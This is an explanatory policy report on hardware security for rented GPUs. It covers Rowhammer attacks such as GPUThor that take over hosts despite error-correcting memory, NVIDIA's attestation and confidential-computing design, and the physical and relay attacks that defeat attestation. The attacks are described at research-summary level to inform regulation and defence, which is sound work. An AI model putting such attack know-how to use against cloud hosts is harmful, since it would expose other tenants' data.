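| GDDRHammer | 758 | off | off | read and changed all host memory |
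| GPUThor, silent error | 114,488 | on | on | full control of the host |
| GPUThor, reported error | 114,488 | on | off | full control of the host |

Lin and colleagues could test the attack with error-correcting memory (ECC) enabled only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider did not let them change the setting on the other three cards. In four memory banks, the attack caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one silent error that let their program continue as if nothing had happened. They took over the host in two ways, and the takeover worked even with the IOMMU on.

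The second way used the errors that ECC did detect. The card is meant to make a detected error harmless by stopping every program, but the A6000 took about 10 milliseconds to do this, during which a program could still use the corrupted data. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in positions that would be useful to an attacker. The attack worked only with the IOMMU off, a setting that Lin and colleagues describe as a common default on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

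ECC still made the attack take roughly 5,000 times as long. With ECC off, GPUThor took over the host through the A6000 in 1.1 minutes, including the search for usable bit flips. With it on, the search took about four days and the takeover just under two minutes. But four days is a short rental, and a card's weak spots stay in the same place, so a tenant could do the search on the card it intends to attack.

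An attacker can also use these errors simply to take a GPU out of service. The A6000 produced about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one ended every program on the card and left it unusable until a reset. Using an earlier estimate that a cloud server takes 0.3 hours to recover, Lin and colleagues calculated that an attacker could keep the machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. They estimate an error every 20 minutes on the more vulnerable A5000. Repeated errors also made NVIDIA's software flag the A6000 as defective within 18 hours, which lets the owner claim a replacement. Lin and colleagues worry that owners could use this to cheat on warranties, but a hostile tenant could also get an operator's healthy card flagged.

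Lin and colleagues demonstrated the takeover with ECC enabled on only one card, which the attacker had to itself. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* overstates this result by describing it as achieved on four cards. The attack depends on predicting where the GPU will place its page tables, and other tenants' activity would make that harder. Nobody has published a test of how much harder.

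However, operators commonly rent out whole cards, and if they do so through containers, an attacker who controls the host controls every tenant on it. The danger is much smaller if the tenant has a whole card inside its own virtual machine and the IOMMU is on, because an attacker who compromises the driver there should gain control only of the virtual machine it already rents.

NVIDIA advised for 13 months that ECC was enough, then changed its advice in a notice dated 21 August 2026, four days before the end of the embargo it had asked the researchers to observe. It now recommends ECC together with the IOMMU, a review of how operators share GPUs, and data-centre products where customers need more assurance. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, summarised the notice for its members and warned that ECC is not a complete protection by itself and that a driver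 update won't fully solve a hardware problem.

### The cards that did not flip

GPUThor produced no bit flips on the other cards Lin and colleagues tested: the A30 (HBM2 memory), the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X), and the A10, laptop RTX 3080, L4, L40 and Ada generation of workstation cards (all GDDR6). AWS rents out the L4 in eighths. If these results hold in general, the problem is confined to a few workstation models, and a strict rule for all shared GPUs would burden many operators for very little benefit.

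These results are not conclusive, because Lin and colleagues searched only 1 GB on each of these cards, out of 24 GB on an L4, with a method they had developed on the older GDDR6 cards. They suggest that a different built-in defence could have defeated the method without making the memory safe, or that the cards may not be vulnerable.

Lin and colleagues pointed out in GPUHammer that HBM's on-die ECC corrects single flips before anyone outside the chip can see them, so a card that reports no flips may still have them. Earlier laboratory work had shown that HBM is not inherently immune, as about 20,000 openings of a row in HBM2 chips could flip bits in a neighbouring one. The HBM cards in these studies were the A100 and A30, both from the Ampere generation, while much of the newest AI work runs on the H100 and its successors.

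Memory type doesn't reliably identify vulnerable cards either. The A10 has the same GA102 processor as the A5000 and A6000 and also uses GDDR6, yet it showed no bit flips. OSG told its members, some of whom have A10s, that NVIDIA had not confirmed the card as vulnerable. Researchers also disagree about which memory some cards use. Hu and colleagues describe the Ada cards' memory as GDDR6X, while Lin and colleagues list it as GDDR6. A regulator who wants to single out vulnerable cards would do better to name the models and update the list than to name a type of memory.

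All of these studies tested NVIDIA cards. AMD has said that ECC will either fix or report Rowhammer damage, but it said so before GPUThor. If AMD uses a code similar to NVIDIA's, three flips in one block would contradict that statement. It is unknown whether anyone can cause this on an AMD card.

### Stronger defences

The most direct remedy is a code that corrects more errors. Lin and colleagues suggest Chipkill, a method from the 1990s that keeps servers running when a whole memory chip fails. It needs more check bits and more memory traffic, and ordinary ECC already slows GDDR6 cards by up to 10%. They leave designing an efficient GPU version to future research.

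HBM3 already goes some way in this direction. Hu and colleagues note that it stores 32 check bits for every 272 bits of data, about 12%, which is nearly twice the share on a GDDR6 card with ECC on. The chip also reports how serious each error was. But researchers have broken on-die ECC before. The 2026 Phoenix attack succeeded against DDR5, the current generation of ordinary computer memory, which has error correction inside the chip.

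Other defences prevent the flips instead of repairing them. With refresh management, the memory controller counts how often programs open rows in each bank. When the count reaches a limit, the controller has to stop opening rows there until the chip has had time for extra refreshes. JEDEC, which writes the industry's memory standards, has included refresh management in its specifications for GDDR6, HBM3 and DDR5. However, Hu and colleagues found in the literature that memory controllers in ordinary processors did not use it, even with DDR5. Lin and colleagues mention some GDDR6X GPUs that do use it, which might explain why those cards showed no bit flips.

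On shared hardware, refresh management could reduce corruption but open another side channel, because the extra refreshes take time and another tenant may be able to measure the delay. *Not So Refreshing*, a 2025 study cited in the GPUThor paper, used refresh management on GPUs as a means of attack.

Per-row activation counting is more precise. The chip keeps a counter for every row, so an attacker can no longer hide one busy row among many others. When a counter reaches its limit, the chip signals the controller to allow a protective refresh. The DDR5 specification includes this method, but in 2025 Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that used it, and none of these studies reports a GPU that does. They also caution that nobody has worked out how much such defences would slow a GPU or how much storage they would need.

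None of this helps an operator who already owns A6000s, because getting new memory chips means buying a new card. Driver changes could help existing cards. Hu and colleagues recommend keeping page tables physically apart from tenants' data, so that a tenant cannot disturb the rows that set its access rights. Lin and colleagues proposed in GPUHammer that the driver place data unpredictably, which would force an attacker to restart the search on each run. NVIDIA would have to make both changes, and the second might slow programs down.

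Two features of data-centre cards limit the damage after a bit flip. Hardware partitions put different tenants' data in different memory channels, which according to Lin and colleagues prevents the kind of tampering with a neighbour's model that GPUHammer demonstrated. Server cards from the A100 onwards have error containment, which stops only the program affected by an uncorrectable error, so a hostile tenant would mostly crash its own program. Error containment does not protect against three flips in one block, because the hardware does not detect them as an error.

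### What an ECC requirement would achieve

A regulator could require operators to keep system-level ECC on for every GPU that several tenants use, at the same time or in turn, and to prevent tenants from switching it off. Operators could then no longer share cards without ECC. The rule would stop GPUHammer, GeForge, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach as demonstrated, and increase the time GPUThor takes on an A6000 from a minute to several days. It would also help tenants who are never attacked, since ECC catches accidental memory errors too.

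Requiring ECC would cost owners of HBM cards almost nothing where it is already on. Nearly all of the cost would fall on owners of GDDR6 cards, who serve many of the customers renting the cheapest shares. The price of a given amount of work on those cards might rise by 3% to 10%, with a little less memory per share. That seems a fair price for protection against four published attacks.

Requiring ECC would not make an A6000 safe to share with strangers, because an operator could comply in full and still lose control of the host to GPUThor. Any rule that names one technique has this weakness. The A5000 is probably worse, since it had almost six times as many double flips as the A6000 in the same test, but nobody has published a trial of it with ECC on.

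Error-correcting memory would also change the effect of some attacks, because many errors that would have corrupted a tenant's data unnoticed would instead crash the card. The medical firm that summarises patients' letters would surely prefer a crash to a wrong summary, but a customer who needs an answer within a second might not. On a card without error containment, a crash also stops every other tenant's work.

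ECC also cannot detect when a faulty processor core calculates a wrong value. The hardware computes check bits for whatever it writes, so a wrong result gets valid check bits. ECC would therefore miss the silent corruption from faulty compute units that worries cloud operators.

Adding the IOMMU would block attacks that use reported errors, leaving only those that use silent ones. Lin and colleagues found one silent error across four of the 384 banks in an A6000. If those four banks were typical, the whole card would contain roughly a hundred, though an estimate from a single event could be far off. An attacker who took about a day to search each bank might need several days to find one.

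A regulator would therefore have to require more than ECC for the four Ampere workstation models. Each tenant would need either a whole server to itself, or a whole card and its own virtual machine with the IOMMU on. An operator who finds that too expensive could still share newer cards, on which these attacks have so far produced no bit flips.

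## How does a GPU prove that it is genuine and running approved firmware?

A tenant cannot see whether an operator has followed any of these rules, because the card is in someone else's building and whoever controls the server can make its software report anything. Attestation gives the tenant evidence that doesn't depend on that software, since the card signs a statement with a key stored only on the card.

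The proof relies on digital signatures and hashes. A device signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement about whose key that is. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint. A measurement is the hash of a piece of firmware or a hardware setting.

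NVIDIA publishes only an outline of its design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the rest on an H100 by modifying the open parts of NVIDIA's software and recording the traffic between the software and the card. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the attestation process is the same on a single card of the newer Blackwell generation.

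### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the medical firm from the earlier example rents a virtual machine with exclusive use of an H100, and will load patients' letters only after checking the card.

1. At manufacture, NVIDIA fixes a secret key in the chip's fuses, a different one for each chip, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The host system and its software never have access to the secret.
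2. When the card starts, code built permanently into the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. Each piece then checks the next. The built-in code is the card's root of trust, and nothing earlier exists that could check it. The card also takes measurements of its firmware and configuration.
3. The card mixes its secret with some of the firmware measurements to produce a second key, the attestation key, and certifies it with the first. Different firmware would therefore produce a different attestation key.
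4. The firm's checking program, which runs inside its virtual machine, collects five certificates that lead from the attestation key back to NVIDIA. Three of them come from the driver, so the program uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
5. The program sends the card a new random number, called a nonce. The card returns a report with that number, 64 measurement records, and the versions of its driver and start-up firmware, for example 550.90.07 and 96.00.9F.00.01. It signs the report with the attestation key.
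6. The program checks the signature and the number. A report that someone recorded last week, when the card was still healthy, would contain the wrong number.
7. The program downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those two versions and compares them with the records.
8. If everything matches, the firm sets the GPU to accept work, and the server that stores the firm's keys releases the one that decrypts its model and letters.

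In the last step, the key server should check the processor as well as the GPU. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a policy that requires both to pass. The firm can also leave the comparison to NVIDIA's remote attestation service. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* notes that the exchange typically happens once, at start-up, and does not delay later requests.

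### What counts as approved

NVIDIA decides which firmware is approved, because it signs the firmware and publishes the reference values. Anyone can download these values from a public NVIDIA service, according to a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body. So a tenant doesn't need the operator's help to get them.

The program looks up reference values for whatever version the card reports, so an outdated version can still pass. NVIDIA can make the check fail by revoking the certificate on an old set of values, but until it does, the tenant has to set its own minimum version. A standard that required only "successful attestation" would also accept outdated versions whose certificates NVIDIA has not revoked.

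The check also doesn't detect changes to the GPU driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user loaded a modified driver and verification still passed. The reply explained that the GPU measures its start-up firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the card, but not the driver itself. The driver runs on the CPU, so the CPU's attestation has to cover it.

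Genuine cards sometimes fail attestation. NVIDIA repairs some H100-generation cards by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes their measurements. It lists five driver versions whose reference values don't allow for this, including the 550.90.07 in the example, and recommends upgrading to 550.127.05 or later. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* says the ninth measurement record may also fail to match, a known problem that the two companies are working to fix. A failed attestation is a good reason to withhold data, but it doesn't by itself show that the operator broke a rule.

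### Protecting data while the GPU works

Attestation establishes the state of the card, but doesn't by itself stop an operator from reading data sent to it. Confidential computing prevents that by blocking the operator's access to the processor, the links and the GPU's memory.

The CPU has to support Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, which encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends AMD's later version, SEV-SNP, which also protects against tampering with memory. The CPU signs its own attestation, which covers the virtual machine's software. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the CPU and an H100 or B200 together. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) includes the GPU's evidence in the statement that an Intel CPU signs. Its prototype could also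 attest which model and data an operation had used, and it slowed common operations by less than 11% compared with confidential computing alone.

A GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the driver encrypts each piece of data again and puts it in an ordinary buffer, where the GPU copies and decrypts it. The driver and the GPU both count the messages and include the count in the encryption, so a message that an attacker records and resends fails verification. A newer method, TDISP, lets the GPU access the virtual machine's memory directly, without the buffer, but the processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it.

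The tenant's data is unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on it. A firewall on the card protects it by blocking the host from that memory and from most of the card's control registers. Gu and colleagues tried to read every register address on an H100 from the host. About 8% returned a nonzero value in normal mode, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses, in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what most of those 1,042 addresses do. The management controller (BMC) can still read anonymous data about the card's health, but nothing belonging to the tenant.

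These protections also help against other tenants. A tenant who took over the host, as in the Rowhammer attacks, would be in the same position as a dishonest operator and should find only encrypted data. When the rental ends, a reset deletes the keys and wipes leftover data from the GPU's memory before the host can see it.

Gu and colleagues found that some information still leaks. The shared buffers contained unencrypted details, such as the position of the next command, and the time a transfer took could reveal its size. An attacker on the host might also be able to repeat, skip or reorder some commands, although it couldn't read or change their contents. The researchers reported these findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the remaining details. The design is not meant to stop an operator from cutting the power, or an attacker from opening the chip package in a laboratory.

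Confidential computing also does not protect the cheapest form of sharing, in which tenants split a single GPU. A protected virtual machine gets one or more whole GPUs, and an evaluation by the security firm CENSUS found that hardware partitions (MIG) were unavailable in confidential mode. Several tenants can still share a server. According to NVIDIA's release notes, its 580 driver series added support for several protected virtual machines on one machine, each with its own GPU.

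### What it costs on Blackwell GPUs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026) compared the same work with and without confidential computing on a server with eight B200s and Intel processors. It found that the GPU's calculations barely slowed and that nearly all the delay came from communication.

Each command the processor sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer because it was encrypted. With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, the serving software sent about 185 commands for each round of new tokens, for an expected delay of about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds on a round that normally took 4.51, so the model produced about a third fewer tokens per second. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling many commands into one. In a synthetic test, bundling all the commands cut the time per round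 from 2.41 times the unprotected time to 1.04 times.

The other slowdown occurs when a model runs across several GPUs, because Blackwell cards also encrypt the NVLink connections between them. This encryption reduced the transfer rate by 10% to 18%.

| Work | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software | 1 B200 | 34–39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 B200 | 2–3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched serving software | 1 B200 | usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
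| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 B200s | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 B200s | about 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 B200s | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (NVIDIA's own test) | B300 server | 1–7.5% |
| Training a 43-billion-weight model | 8 B200s | 11% longer per step |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model | 8 B200s | 13% longer per step, 24% in a lower-precision format |

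The worst result came from software that waited for each new token to travel back to the processor before starting the next round. Asad and Grunseid moved that copying to the background. The two rows in the table are not a fair comparison because the patched test used a much larger model, whose rounds take longer, so fixed delays matter less. In another test on one GPU, the patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed. The patches were not yet standard in the common serving programs, so a tenant who turns on confidential mode without them may lose a third of the speed.

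NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but in its table only two of 14 combinations of load and prompt length lost 2% or less. The average loss was just under 4%, near the lower end of the 3% to 10% loss from error-correcting memory (ECC) on some GDDR6 cards.

Short answers lose the most performance on multi-GPU servers, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt and much less for each token of the answer. The medical firm's summaries are about 80 tokens long, so the firm would probably lose 14% or more if it spread a large model over eight cards. Using a single card would avoid the NVLink overhead.

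Asad and Grunseid found that copying data to the GPU ran at 3.5 to 10 GB a second with protection, depending on the test, against about 52 without it. At those speeds, loading a 100 GB model would take 10 to 29 seconds instead of about two, assuming the disk can keep up. An operator who switches a card between customers every few minutes will notice the delay, but a tenant who rents for a month won't. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation and starting a protected virtual machine take.

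### Which chips support it

NVIDIA was the first company to sell a GPU with confidential computing, starting with the Hopper generation.

| NVIDIA generation | Examples | Confidential computing | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100, A10, RTX A6000 | no | not protected |
| Ada | L4, L40 | no | not protected |
| Hopper | H100, H200, H20, H800 | yes | unencrypted, so one tenant takes all eight GPUs |
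| Blackwell | B200, B300, RTX PRO 6000 | yes | encrypted between up to eight B200s or B300s |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin NVL72 | yes | encrypted across the rack |

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* calls Rubin the third generation of the technology and advertises a version for bare-metal servers. The bare-metal version could matter to the largest AI developers, who usually rent such servers. According to VentureBeat, the Rubin rack encrypts every connection.

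Less is public about other makers' chips. AMD's server processors can provide the CPU side of the protection for an NVIDIA GPU. VentureBeat describes AMD's Helios rack as an alternative based on open standards, but that doesn't show whether a tenant can attest its GPUs. Researchers have built confidential computing into other AI accelerators. A regulator writing a rule for every AI chip would need the same details from AMD, and from Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own clouds.

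Open specifications would make such a rule easier to write. The main one is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry group DMTF. It defines the messages a component uses to request another component's certificates and measurements and to set up an encrypted connection. Google Cloud's programming interface describes the raw GPU report as an SPDM request and response. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists network cards, from the ConnectX-7 to the ConnectX-9, and an NVLink switch that use the same protocol, so attestation can extend beyond the GPU to the network. SWID and CoRIM are standard formats for reference values.

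### Does the report cover error correction?

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 fields in the attestation result for each GPU, including the hardware model, the firmware versions, whether the nonce and measurements matched, and whether debugging was on. None of them covers ECC, so a tenant cannot use the result to check whether ECC is on.

The measurements behind those fields might still cover the ECC setting. NVIDIA lists "Static HW Configurations" among the card's measurements, and the failures after memory repairs confirm that some memory hardware details affect the result. However, NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows a Blackwell reference file whose entries have names like "Measurement_0" and no description, so an outsider cannot tell whether switching ECC off would change any of them. The owner of a card that can attest and lets users switch ECC off could find out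 by comparing reports taken with ECC on and off.

NVIDIA could settle the question by publishing a list that explains each GPU measurement. For its network cards, NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* already explains numbered measurements individually, including the device identifier and the minimum firmware security version.

An ECC check would be most useful on older workstation cards, where operators can leave ECC off. These cards cannot provide attestation because they cannot run in confidential mode. According to TechSpot, NVIDIA advises reading their ECC setting through the management controller or the host. Operators can do this, and OSG told its administrators in August 2026 to check for themselves, but it gives tenants no signed evidence. An ECC rule therefore needs some other form of proof.

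### Two different requirements

A standard could require shared GPUs to support attestation, or require operators to let tenants and regulators use attestation on GPUs that support it.

Requiring GPUs that support confidential computing would exclude cards such as the A100 and L4, including many of the cheapest rentals. It would also achieve little on its own, because an operator could buy H100s, leave confidential mode off and still comply, and its tenants would be no better able to check anything. Such a rule makes most sense for new purchases, or for customers whose data justify the price of a whole modern card.

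Requiring access would cost much less, because it needs no new hardware. An operator with capable cards would have to turn on confidential mode when a tenant asks, give the tenant a virtual machine with its own driver, and pass on the processor's evidence as well as the GPU's. It would also have to let the tenant's program reach the services that provide reference values and revocation checks. Some large clouds already do much of this. Google Cloud lets customers attest the GPU, the driver or both, and Alibaba Cloud rents machines that combine Intel TDX with a GPU in confidential mode. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) proposes a common format for attestation results on Microsoft Azure. The slowdown would affect only tenants who asked for confidential mode.

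Neither rule would make the evidence easier to interpret, since operators can't explain measurements that NVIDIA has not described. CENSUS criticised the design because nobody outside NVIDIA can verify the firmware at the root of the chain, and because it relies heavily on trust in the vendors. Chip makers would therefore need a separate duty to publish what each measurement covers and to keep reference values available for as long as operators rent out the card. An access rule could start with the Hopper and Blackwell cards now in service, even if a hardware rule had to wait until operators replaced the older ones.

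## What can attestation not prove?

The medical firm's attestation check can succeed at every step while someone reads its patients' letters. The firm would still not know who can open the server, whether the GPU that signed the report is the one doing the work, what has happened since start-up, or whether the chip maker's firmware has undiscovered flaws.

### Someone with access to the server

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked servers that they could open and whose operating system they controlled. Their second-hand equipment cost under $1,000, compared with earlier estimates of around $170,000 for this kind of attack. They tested a fifth-generation Intel Xeon and an AMD Zen 5 processor. Intel's October 2025 notice, also titled *TEE.fail*, adds the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6.

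On the Intel machine, whose attestation status was fully up to date, the researchers extracted the key used to authenticate its reports. They could then sign a valid report for any computer, including one with no protection. On the AMD machine, they extracted a signing key that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine.

A GPU in confidential mode protects data only in its own memory and on the way to and from its virtual machine. The tenant relies on the CPU's report to know that the virtual machine is protected. Chuang and colleagues used a forged CPU report to run two applications, a programming tool and a front end for a language model, without any protection. Both applications still passed NVIDIA's check. The researchers did this without breaking a GPU, by presenting a genuine report from one in another computer.

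The data centre operator already has physical access to the servers, and protection from the operator is the main reason to pay for confidential computing. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists others who might get access: a technician or contractor, someone who tampers with a server during shipping, and authorities who compel the operator to let them in.

The DDRop attack, published in September 2026, needs one brief period of physical access to the server and a device built from $159 of parts. Earlier devices were bulky and slowed the server's memory, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed. On Intel's TDX, the researchers read another tenant's protected memory and got a backdoored virtual machine to pass attestation as a trusted one. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD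 confidential computing defenses*.

AMD and Intel consider attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports AMD's announcement that it plans no fix, and Intel said the attack did not change its earlier position. Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it cannot repair the memory encryption on current processors with an update. Intel's older consumer chips resisted these attacks but could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel introduced the weakness when it gave up part of that protection to cover 1 TB on servers. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

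Intel advises tenants to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues argue in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that a large cloud company can be trusted with this, because it would lose more in reputation and future revenue by tampering with its own servers than it could gain. That assumes customers would find out, but they would see little sign of a small device that doesn't slow the server. The argument is also weaker for a small operator with less reputation to lose, and it doesn't cover a bribed technician.

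Chip makers can sometimes reduce the damage. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists December 2025 updates that fix another physical attack, although AMD considers that attack out of scope. Intel recommends a stronger memory-integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, against the earlier Battering RAM attack. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this mode would stop DDRop from tampering with other tenants' virtual machines, but an attacker could still forge the attestation report for their own virtual machine. A standard could require the updates and the stronger mode, but it would also need physical controls, such as locks, cameras and a record of who opened which server.

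GPUs with HBM are harder to attack in this way because their memory is inside the chip package, and Gu and colleagues say that probing it would probably destroy the chip. But the package does not protect everything. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes how a researcher who publishes as Kate changed factory-locked fuses on the GA100, the chip in the A100. She needed one to 48 hours per card and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to design her equipment.

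The GA100 is older than GPU confidential computing, so Kate's work did not expose an attestation key. Changing a fuse is also different from reading a secret out of one. But newer GPUs store their attestation secret in fuses, and nobody has publicly shown whether a similar attack works on them.

### A genuine report from another GPU

A GPU's report proves that a genuine card signed it recently, but not that the same card is processing the tenant's data. That is how the two unprotected applications passed NVIDIA's check. Rezabek and colleagues point out the same gap in CPU reports, which certify what code is running but not where.

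The tenant's own connection to the server has a similar weakness. Someone can redirect it to another machine that runs identical software and has an equally valid report. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, describes a common remedy in which the virtual machine puts a fingerprint of the connection's encryption key into a 64-byte field of the signed report. The tenant then checks that the fingerprint matches the key.

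This may not be enough. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying it, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The affected products include the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. Sakurai is less worried about the stronger methods because he thinks an attacker can defeat them only by stealing a key from protected memory, which takes a physical attack if the software has no flaws. If he is right, the tenant mainly needs to know that the machine is somewhere an attacker cannot open it.

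One way to tie a GPU to its server is to put the GPU's report inside the report the CPU signs. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that does this and also requires all later reports from a virtual machine to come from the same internet address. These measures make it harder to swap the GPU or move the work elsewhere, but an attacker with a stolen CPU key could still sign the combined report.

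Other schemes add a signature from someone who knows where the machine is. Sakurai compares his scheme with several others, including the first four in the table.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for cloud companies registered with it | only AMD processors |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | the machine's owner | only Intel processors |
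| Data Center Execution Assurance (Rezabek and colleagues) | the cloud company, through a second security component | tested only on Intel; 300–550 milliseconds per report from that component |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | several organisations, by majority vote | costly checks, such as members visiting the machine |
| TEE Anchor (Sakurai) | any organisation the tenant trusts | depends entirely on that organisation's physical security |

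Intel's scheme is moving towards a common format. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in July, defines the endorsement as a signed statement that a specific machine belongs to a named owner.

TEE Anchor works similarly but covers Intel, AMD and Arm. An organisation signs the unique identifier of each CPU it controls, and the tenant compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. If an attacker forges a report with a key stolen from another machine, the identifiers don't match. The comparison added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

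All five schemes in the table cover the CPU or its server, not the GPU. The same approach could extend to GPUs because NVIDIA gives each chip its own certificate. A standard could require every operator to publish a signed list of the CPUs and GPUs in each server, and to remove from the list any server it sells or scraps. The medical firm could then reject a report from a GPU that was not in the server the firm had rented.

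A dishonest operator could still list a server that it had tampered with. An outside auditor would be a better signatory, which Sakurai's scheme would allow, but the auditor would have to inspect the servers often enough to notice changes.

### After the check

If the medical firm rents a server for 30 days and checks it only at start-up, it has no evidence about the last 29.

Checking again takes little time. Judging by Sakurai's figures, verifying an Intel report takes about 14 milliseconds, not counting the time to produce and send it. An hourly check could reveal that someone had restarted the server with different firmware, or that the maker had since revoked a certificate.

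Repeated checks cannot detect an attacker who takes control of running firmware without changing anything the chip measures. Intel's TDX has registers that can record software loaded after start-up, but Rezabek and colleagues note that AMD's SEV-SNP currently takes measurements only at launch.

An attestation report also covers only some of the equipment a tenant depends on. On a B300 server, the operator can divide eight GPUs among several protected tenants. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs, lists what such a tenant can verify: the CPU's evidence, the GPU's confidential mode and readiness, and the health of the GPU links as seen from its own virtual machine. The host still manages the switches that connect the GPUs.

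Attestation cannot prove that approved firmware is free of undiscovered flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports ETH Zurich research showing that a malicious operator could read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors and forge its attestation report. The attack succeeded every time and needed neither physical access nor code inside the victim's virtual machine.

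The researchers told AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* dates the fix for the EPYC 9005 series to 26 November 2025, but tenants had no public warning that a valid report might be false until the flaw became public in April 2026. They could then insist on the fixed version, because AMD's notice lists the minimum security version for each affected processor. This kind of flaw is easier to handle than TEE.fail, which no update can fix.

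Revocation is meant to cover the time between the discovery of a flaw and its repair, but it can be slow. After researchers published flaws in Intel's SGX in 2022, vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months, according to a timeline on Unmitigated Risk, a security blog. Revoking quickly cuts off honest operators who are still waiting for a fix, but delay leaves tenants relying on machines the maker knows are vulnerable.

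A standard could set a deadline for makers to mark vulnerable versions as untrusted, leaving operators enough time to install the fix. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that vouches for a machine can also withdraw its endorsement immediately, without waiting for the maker. That helps if the organisation is honest and knows about the problem.

Some leaks will never lead to revocation because the chip maker does not count them as flaws. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to a method, demonstrated on Intel's TDX, of tracing which parts of memory a protected virtual machine uses. AMD considers all the techniques known and outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and advises software developers to write programs that don't reveal secrets in this way. The medical firm could therefore have a valid report, fully updated firmware and an honest chip maker, and still leak information through its own software.

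### Relying on the chip maker

Tenants can check a GPU's attestation report themselves, but the certificates, approved firmware, reference values and revocation service come from NVIDIA. If someone stole NVIDIA's signing keys, or a government forced NVIDIA to approve altered firmware, a compromised card could pass every check. SC Media reports that researchers and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency (BSI) question whether confidential computing can provide real digital sovereignty, and that the need to trust the hardware maker remains unresolved.

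Outsiders also have trouble finding out whether the design works, which Gu and colleagues attribute to closed software and the system's complexity as well as the lack of a full specification. Their source for the order in which the card's security processors start was an NVIDIA engineer's post on a developer forum. They could not establish which of two processors produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and the other in its patents.

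Researchers identified six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU, but could not assess the one CUDA uses because its software is closed-source. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running general programs on its GPUs, so this route matters most to an ordinary AI workload. The researchers also tested only a single H100, because their system did not support confidential mode across several GPUs.

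Open firmware would make the maker's claims easier to check. If NVIDIA published the source code and a way to build exactly the same file from it, anyone could compile the firmware, compare its hash with the measurement in the report, and look for flaws in the code. Rezabek and colleagues describe the same need for the software layer that some clouds place beneath a protected virtual machine. Microsoft's layer was closed-source until it released an open-source version, OpenHCL.

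NVIDIA has published the source code for its Linux kernel driver modules and attestation tools, but not for the firmware inside the card. The company might object that publishing the firmware would help competitors and attackers. A less demanding rule would let independent laboratories examine the code in confidence and publish their conclusions. Outside researchers have already found problems with less access, including Fabricked and the unencrypted details in NVIDIA's shared buffers.

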